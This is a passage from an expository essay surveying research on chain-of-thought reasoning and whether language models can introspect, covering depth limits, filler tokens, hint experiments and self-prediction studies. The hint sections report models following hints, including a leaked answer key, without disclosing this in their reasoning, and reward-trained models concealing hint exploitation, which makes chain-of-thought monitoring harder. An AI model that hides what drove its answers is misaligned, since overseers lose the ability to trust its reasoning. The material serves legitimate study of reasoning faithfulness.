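| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known practical example |
| About n | Any task that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the rotations |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

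The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The upper limit in the first row has held up so far. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain inside TC⁰.

These results concern inputs of growing length, so a deep enough model can still solve any particular length in one pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the rotation problem to measure how many rotations models of different depths can track. Without a chain of thought, a two-layer model tracked about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Models can track more rotations than they have layers, presumably because a layer can combine many neighbouring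 pairs at once.

The four-layer models were always right, even for 128 rotations, when they had a chain that recorded the orientation after every rotation. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 orientations.

He and colleagues also gave the problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest model solved 62% of problems with four rotations. Without a chain, no model exceeded 3%. Limited depth probably doesn't explain this failure, because four rotations should fit easily into dozens of layers. Without a chain, the models did just as badly on a version of the clock problem, which one pass can solve in principle. They had probably never learned to do either task in a single pass.

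### Dots in place of words

A chain of thought gives the model extra positions as well as words, and each position has its own column of layers. To separate these two benefits, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small four-layer transformers to solve a puzzle after a row of dots in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). In the puzzle, called 3SUM, the model gets a list of codes and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

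For lists of 12 codes, models that answered immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, and models that first processed the dots scored 100%. A dot's column can attend to two codes and add them, and its next layer can look for a third code that completes the set. The final position then checks whether any dot found one. To test whether the computation at the dots contributed to the answer, the researchers retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the dots.

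Dots add width but no depth, because they are the same whatever the earlier layers computed and so can't carry a late-layer result back to the early layers. A transformer with a polynomial number of dots therefore stays in TC⁰ and still can't solve the rotation problem. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a stricter limit for a simplified transformer whose heads each attend to a single position. This transformer can't decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones with any polynomial number of dots, but it can with a written chain about as long as the string. Heads in real models can average over many positions, so the proof doesn't apply directly to those models.

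Models don't easily learn to use dots. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71%. Mixing in ordinary step-by-step chains didn't help in eight of nine runs, because each step in those chains depended on earlier ones. Training worked when the data also spelled out the pairwise sums, which the model could compute in parallel across the dots. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but those models are too old for the results to be strong evidence about current ones.

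The dots are an extreme case for self-report, because a reader of the transcript would learn nothing from them about how the model solved the puzzle. To give a correct account of the hidden sums, the model would have to use the cached activations at the dots or solve the puzzle again.

### When the answer depends on the text

A chain of thought can be part of the computation, so that the answer depends on its contents, or it can describe processing that happened elsewhere in the network. A single sentence can do both. For example, when a model tracking an object through several rotations writes down the orientation after the third, it describes an intermediate result and also supplies it to the fourth step.

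There is good evidence that answers to hard problems depend on the text of the chain of thought. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's chain with filler, its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition fell by 82 percentage points. But shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model or test. The researchers forced each model to answer immediately after the chain, so it only needed to find the sentence that stated the answer. When they kept only the first half of the chain, Qwen3-32B got 33.3% right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38.3% of those halves. These tests show that the model reads its final answer from the text, but not whether each earlier sentence contributed to that answer.

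Many sentences in a chain of thought may contribute little to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of a model's thinking steps had minimal effect on its answers to math questions. It also reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones without harming its performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares chains of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory.

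The depth results limit how far this comparison can go. If a task needs more serial steps than one pass can perform, the text has to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. But He and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or readable by people. The words could carry those results in a way human readers would misinterpret. If one pass is enough for the task, the answer need not depend on the chain at all.

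### Learning about oneself by reading

A model that has solved a rotation problem in writing can look up the orientation it reached after the third step and report it correctly. If the answer depended on that written step, the report describes part of how the model reached the answer. The report still fails Lindsey's criterion of internality, because anyone else with the transcript could give the same report.

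Ackerman illustrates this with an imaginary person who is asked whether she knows where a dish is. She says it is in the cupboard, hears herself say so, and concludes that she must know. He is reluctant to call this introspection, since she has no advantage over someone who overheard her. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) is more permissive and counts written reasoning that leads to a self-report as a minimal form of introspection, even if the user can't see the reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, so a model may be able to read things about itself that its users can't.

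Written reasoning also complicates the injection experiments. Zou and colleagues left the visible input unchanged so that the model could not detect an injection from the text. This is enough only if the model answers immediately, because otherwise the injection can affect its written reasoning and the model can detect it there.

Having a model reread its own text can be useful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models checked their own written solutions for illogical steps in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so a user would still have to check which warnings were right.

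The study's suggestion that the strongest models know they are making logical errors goes further than the evidence. The new session contained none of the activations from the original one, so the model could assess its solution only from the text. It may not have detected the errors until then.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

A hint experiment tests whether a chain of thought mentions something known to have influenced the answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

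disclosure rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switched answers

The idea goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. In one of their tests, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the correct answer to every example in the prompt was the first option. The models followed this pattern in their own answers but did not mention it in their explanations.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from two standard knowledge tests. In that study, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers the hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young used the same six categories with 12 open models and 498 questions, and his hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Some gave the opinion of a Stanford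 professor, some claimed that the model had chosen the option before, and others appeared to reveal the answer key.

In Young's experiment, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

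The scoring method also matters. Young's main method was to ask Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method searched for telltale phrases first and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint provided | Disclosure, main judge | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
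| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by the automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The problem is clearest with the professor's opinion, which the models nearly always mentioned, though in many cases the judge didn't think their reasoning relied on it. A model can mention a hint without introspection because the hint is in the prompt. To know that the hint changed its answer, the model would need some information about what it would otherwise have chosen. Disclosure rates therefore don't measure self-knowledge.

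A model that doesn't mention an influence may still have access to it. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so it was evidently able to mention hints. Training may also discourage disclosure. Chen and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

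The answer the user sees reveals less than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched nearly the same cases for hint-related keywords and found them only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. These figures are rough because the keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". A short answer may also omit the hint just because it omits most of the reasoning.

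*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test closer to how AI agents work. The researchers gave 15 open models information about a person's preferences, such as political views, and then asked a question whose answer those preferences might sway. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

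All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all cases with a cue in which the model's answer followed the preference but the model did not state the decision in its chain of thought. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 points on this second measure.

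Some of the answers given without mentioning the cue may not have been influenced by it. Across the four conditions, answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time. Each preference had two sides, so a model that ignored the cue would often have matched the preference by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but that doesn't show which side it would have picked if it had to choose.

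A model's activations can contain information about a hint's influence before the model has written anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes at that point to predict whether a model would use a hint. The probes did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the chain did better. As with other probes, this doesn't establish that the model itself uses the information, but a chain that omits the hint can leave out information that a probe would find in the activations.

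These results matter to developers who rely on chains of thought to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI said in September 2026 that misbehaviour had become harder to detect this way in its GPT-6 Astra model.

### Whether room to write improves self-report

Writing could help a model introspect by giving it more passes to process a faint internal signal. In several open models, the middle layers favoured "yes" after an injection, but the last layers reversed that preference. If the model wrote down that something seemed odd before answering, later passes could take that into account.

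Ackerman tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.1 in his Delegate Game, a more elaborate version of the game in which a model can answer a question or pass. When he stopped telling the model to reply with a single token, it often wrote text that sounded introspective, but its introspective performance stayed the same, very marginal at best. He ran this test informally on one model and gave no figures, so he could have missed a modest improvement.

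Young cites a less direct comparison by Feng and colleagues, who found that reasoning models disclosed hints substantially more often than similar models without reasoning training. Feng and colleagues tested only hints that invited the model to agree with someone, and the two kinds of model differ in training as well as in how much they can write.

The study in which models checked their own solutions included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. Both versions flagged every solution with a confirmed illogical step (5 with thinking, 13 without). The thinking version wrongly flagged 43% of its remaining solutions, compared with 71% for the other. The lower rate may not mean that thinking improved the checking, because each version judged a different set of solutions, its own.

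*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested whether models could report changes to their activations, either immediately or after completing a task, when they could also read their own output. In the three models that took the broader set of tests, the reports were no better than chance with either timing. Reports were also no better than chance across all eight models, although a probe detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. The models had at most 15 billion parameters, fewer than most of the models that had reported injected concepts.

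One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer about whether anything had changed, but it stated lower confidence in that answer when something had. Its confidence ratings would distinguish a randomly chosen altered run from a randomly chosen unaltered one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings therefore contained some information about the change that the yes-or-no answers did not.

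After the researchers trained a model specifically to report such changes, it did so almost perfectly. The other models seem to have lacked a learned connection between their activations and their reports, and reading their own output did not make up for it. But that output was the answer to an unrelated task, and none of the models had a chance to reason in writing about whether its activations had changed.

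No published experiment seems to compare a model's reports of injected concepts with and without a chain of thought. Such an experiment would have to record whether the model claimed to detect something before its text mentioned the concept. It would also need a second model to read the chain and make the same judgement, a check similar to one Ackerman suggests for thinking models. If the second model did as well as the first, the chain would have helped only by producing evidence that anyone could read.

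## Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

If a second model can reach the same conclusion as the first by reading a transcript, an outsider could work out everything in the first model's report. Researchers disagree about whether such a report still counts as introspection.

### Three definitions

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, by Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, uses the most permissive definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. The state can influence the report by any route, including through text.

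Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model from Google to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times. They reject this as mimicry of how human writers talk about their work.

The example they accept concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before converting the logits to probabilities:

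probability of a token = exp(its logit / T) ÷ sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

The sampling program divides the logits by the temperature, T. A high T shrinks all the logits together, as entropy neurons do, so the program picks unlikely tokens more often. The division happens after the last layer, so no layer receives T as an input.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love, and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence, which led to the answer. They offer it as an illustration and note that the model's judgement is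 not always right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this makes introspection too easy. If someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly report a fever. The fever caused her report, but she learned about it by reading an instrument. They require privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. Gemini's guess doesn't meet this requirement because anyone can read the sentence about elephants.

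In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova makes the related objection that a model judging its temperature from a text could make the same judgement about any other system that had produced the text. She draws on Sydney Shoemaker's view that people who introspect can't be mistaken about whose mental state they are reporting. Comșa and Shanahan themselves point out that a model given another model's conversation would continue the conversation as if it were its own.

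*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection by where the knowledge comes from. A model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and asked the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" does not qualify, because the training data or the prompt probably contains it. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might qualify, unless the model had received so much negative feedback on such problems that another model could draw the same conclusion.

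The two stricter definitions can conflict. Suppose a model works out internally how it would answer a question and reports only the second letter of that answer. An outsider may be unable to derive the letter from the model's training data, so the report can meet Binder and colleagues' definition. But an outsider could run the model on the question and read off the letter with about as much computation, which seems to rule the report out under Song and colleagues' definition. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability*, which is dated 2024 but discusses later work, deliberately excludes this case by giving the outsider access to the model's inputs and outputs.

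### Guessing the temperature

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with four newer models from OpenAI and Google. They asked each model to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported their temperature as "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

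They then had each model judge sentences written by itself and by the other three. No model beat chance, and models judged their own sentences no better than others did.

This is weak evidence against privileged access to temperature in these models, because the writers and judges both scored at chance and the task may have been too hard for either. The comparison also put the writers at a disadvantage. They reflected on each sentence at the same temperature at which they had written it, which was sometimes high enough to make text erratic, while the judges always ran at temperature zero.

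A model could in principle do better than an outside reader. The cache contains nearly finished versions of the model's earlier predictions, so later layers could detect that many of the sampled tokens had been unlikely, which is a sign of high temperature. Llama 3.1 70B has a signal for how surprising each token is. The models in this experiment either lack such a signal or don't use it to answer this question.

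### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues designed an experiment in which the outsider gets the best possible preparation:

1. Finetune a model on 30,000 questions about how it would respond to various prompts, and call the result M1.
2. Finetune a different model, M2, on the same number of questions about M1's responses.
3. Ask both about M1's responses in tasks that were not part of the training.

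A typical question asks for the second character of the model's response to "Near the summits of Mount". If M1 would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

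GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable overall. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. So its predictions had partly followed its behaviour, although the finetuning included no questions about itself.

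The models also learned something about how likely they were to give different answers, although the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should give "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. Llama's average error in these probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training, but was 21.3 after training across models.

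However, no model did better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review it would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of its response. After training, Llama could predict fairly well whether hints or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer (74.5%), but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better (76.5%), so Llama showed no more insight than an outsider in this case.

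Binder and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the models simulate themselves. In their account, some layers compute the response the model would give, and later layers extract the property the question is about. This would explain the failures with reviews and stories, since one pass can't compose a long text. It would also explain why changing the model's behaviour changed its predictions, because both come from the same weights. Such a mechanism would use shared machinery and would not need one component to monitor another.

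### A twin as the observer

A model may predict its own behavior best only because no other model is as similar to it. A woman can often predict what her identical twin will order in a restaurant without access to her twin's mind, by thinking about what she would order herself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built a test around this problem. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including near twins, which were copies of OLMo 2 trained from different random starting weights. For pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, they measured what each model's probabilities implied:

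direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match its near twin's.

The models didn't do this. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. More similar models matched each other better, but a model matched itself no better than this similarity predicted. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result, even for random strings of words with no right answer.

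Song and colleagues suggest that finetuning and similarity might also explain the earlier self-prediction results, but they didn't rerun that experiment. The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues' models had no training in self-report, and Binder and colleagues' models did little better before training than if they had always given the most common answer. The finetuned GPT-4o also predicted its new answers better than those of its earlier version. The two versions were very similar, so general similarity is probably not the whole explanation.

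A direct test would train M1's near twin to predict M1. If the twin did as well as M1, M1's advantage would come from having the right sort of weights and would not show that M1 was reading its own states. Neither study includes this test.

### Games in place of self-reports

Language models are trained on so many human self-reports that they can produce convincing ones without introspecting. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts methods from research on animals, which have to show what they know about themselves through their choices.

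In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose earlier performance is in the prompt. The aim is for the team to get as many correct answers as possible.

Ackerman compared each choice with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. A model could also choose well by using signs that a question is hard, so he removed the effects of features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also removed the effect of the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation was positive for many models but never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better.

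A model may accurately detect how confident it is and still be wrong, so whether it answered correctly earlier is a crude measure of its self-knowledge. Ackerman also measured how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, and the correlation between this spread and the choice to delegate reached almost 0.5 for the best model. The model can't access its final probabilities, so he infers that an earlier signal related to them influences the choice. Some models were also reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which would hide some of their self-knowledge.

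The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and learns, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. It doesn't see that answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else. Changing the prompt can change an answer by itself, so a neutral version tells the model that its response was lost in transmission. The score is:

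(changed answers after "wrong" − changed answers after "lost") ÷ (100% − changed answers after "lost")

For example, a model that changes 40% of its answers when told they were wrong and 20% when told they were lost scores 25%. Some recent models had modest success, but they were not the models that did well at delegating. Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's own output is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one. This is evidence against a single monitor that does both. Some models may have succeeded by other strategies, but none of the alternatives he tested explained the results of OpenAI's GPT models.

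Neither game compares the player with an observer. The correlations are evidence that models use some internal information about their confidence, but they don't show that another model, after studying the player's record, would be worse than the player at choosing which questions the player should delegate.

### Training models to report

Researchers have also trained models to describe their own states or properties. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) says Plunkett and colleagues (2025) showed that finetuned models could accurately report the weights behind their decisions. These weights are numbers for how much each attribute counts, such as price relative to size when choosing a flat. An outsider could estimate the same weights from a long enough record of the model's choices. The model would have privileged access if its report were more accurate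 than an outsider's estimate made with the same effort.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa finetuned seven models to report injected concepts in *Steering Awareness* (2025). On concepts left out of training, the best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false positives on clean inputs. Claude Opus 4.1, which had no such training, both detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at its best setting.

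The trained models were also easier to steer than the originals, on both factual and safety tests. Detecting an injection evidently did not help them resist it, so they had acquired some monitoring without the corresponding control. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the detection mechanism is spread over much of the network, not localised in one circuit. Successive layers gradually turn many different injected vectors towards one shared direction.

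### Whether training adds the access

These results could mean that finetuning builds a monitor or that it teaches the model to report information it already had. Much finetuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Binder and colleagues used for Llama. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small addition, the product of two thin matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns and the inner dimension of B × A is 16, the adapter adds 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 64 million in W. Researchers can detach the adapter, and the original model will run as before.

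An adapter is therefore separable in an obvious way. But if removing it stopped the reports, that would not show that the monitoring happened inside it. Removing a radio's loudspeaker also silences the radio, although another part receives the signal.

Asking what the adapter could have learned from its training examples is more informative. Llama's probability estimates improved even though the examples contained only the most likely answers, which is good evidence that training drew out information the model already had. The constant bias vector that raised detection in Gemma 3 27B is similar evidence.

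A LoRA adapter is more flexible because its contribution changes with the input, so it could learn a new detector from examples of injections. Rubin and colleagues found that injections leave a readable trace even in an untrained network, and training could lead a model to use a trace it did not use before. High detection rates after finetuning are therefore weak evidence that the original model had access to the injection. If finetuning created the detector, it is a learned circuit that researchers produced on purpose.

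### Explainers outside the model

Engineers can also train a separate system to explain a model, such as a sparse autoencoder, or a decoder that describes the model's activations in words. Like probes, these systems can be accurate whether or not the model has a monitor of its own.

Li and colleagues (November 2025) trained models to predict the results of interpretability experiments on themselves. They report that models explained their own computations better than other models could on three types of explanation, and that the advantage was greatest when there was little training data. One would expect this if a model already represents the relevant information in a form it can use, while another model has to learn to interpret it.

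Li expects this advantage to hold for many other kinds of self-explanation, because a model has direct access to its own computations and an outsider sees only what it is given. But a transformer's access is only partial, since its later layers can't read the attention weights or the values inside an MLP. Researchers can give an outside explainer both, as well as the output of the final layer, so the outsider may have better information about how the model reached a result.

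The definition counts a model as introspective when it outperforms outside explainers, so Li's further claim that introspective methods are better than those explainers is true only by definition. Whether a model outperforms them has to be tested for each kind of question.

The questions also have to be hard enough. Anyone could guess that "Paris" and "capital" affected a model's answer to "Paris is the capital of" more than "the" did, so a model that gets this right may have learned only which words usually matter. Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the explanations it learned may no longer be true. An outside explainer avoids this problem because the model it studies stays the same.

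### Ratings of states nobody injected

Injection experiments test models on states that rarely arise in normal use. Martorell and Bianchi instead studied states that arise in ordinary conversation. They call these emotive states but don't claim that the models feel anything.

Researchers generated 40 conversations of ten turns each between Llama 3.2 3B and a simulated user, on topics such as meal planning. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9, without showing it its previous ratings. They compared each rating with a probe's measurement of the model's activations during its last reply, before the question appeared. To build the happiness probe, they had told the model to act happy or sad, averaged its activations in each case, and subtracted one average from the other.

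The written ratings were almost useless, because the model kept repeating the same one or two numbers for some states. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the averaged rating is 7.4, although the written reply would normally be 7. In the main experiment, these averaged ratings matched the probes fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. When random directions replaced the probes, the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.17. As with injected concepts, the written answer contained less information than the probabilities.

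The results for other sizes of Llama were mixed. This table gives the rank correlation between rating and probe under matched conditions:

| State | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Interest | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Impulsivity | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Focus | −0.08 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that this ability can grow with model size. Their average across states rises steadily, but it leaves out two cases in which steering along the probe moved the rating the wrong way. They also tuned the probes for the 3-billion-parameter model, so poor probes may explain some of the failures.

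To test for causation, they steered the 3-billion-parameter model along each probe's direction while replaying the same conversations. The ratings moved as expected for all four states, so they depended on more than the words of the conversation. But steering towards happiness could also make high numbers more likely without the model registering anything about its state, which would be causal bypassing.

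Steering towards focus also made the happiness ratings more accurate, but most other combinations had no reliable effect. Martorell and Bianchi infer that introspection may not be a single ability that improves or worsens for all states together.

The experiment also needs an observer for comparison. A cheerful reply probably scores high on the happiness probe, and any reader can see that it is cheerful. If another model could rate Llama's happiness from the transcript and match the probe as well as Llama does, Llama's ratings would not be evidence of privileged access.

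### The control that injection studies lack

Nisbett and Wilson used this kind of comparison in their 1977 work on human self-explanation. In one experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. People who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Participants were bad at saying which words had influenced them.

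Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess which words would affect which answers. The outsiders were wrong about the real effects too, but their guesses closely matched what the subjects believed had influenced them. Both groups seemed to rely on the same general ideas about what affects people. Since both did badly, the result doesn't show that people lack privileged access to states they can report accurately.

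Most injection studies report how often a model is right but don't measure how well an observer would do. When the answer is a simple "yes" or "no", a model can easily beat an observer who sees only the text, because the text before the answer contains no clues.

A model has more trouble outperforming an observer who can read its activations. In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, a linear probe found the altered sentence more often than the model did. Song and colleagues would count a case as introspection if an outsider needed a computationally intensive probe to learn what the model reports. Running a linear probe takes little compute, but someone first has to train it on labelled examples. Whether the model has privileged access here depends on whether that training counts toward the computation the observer needs.

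The comparison with an observer who sees only the text matters more for naming the concept, because the correct name can come late in a reply, after the steering has already affected the text. Researchers could stop the reply just before the name and ask an unsteered copy of the model to guess the concept. If the steered model were right more often than the copy, its extra accuracy would have to come from something other than the visible text.

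The same control would work for explanations like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Researchers could ask a second model how Claude had reached 95. If the second model also described carrying the one, both explanations could have come from what the models had read about arithmetic, just as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects and outsiders shared mistaken ideas about detergent.
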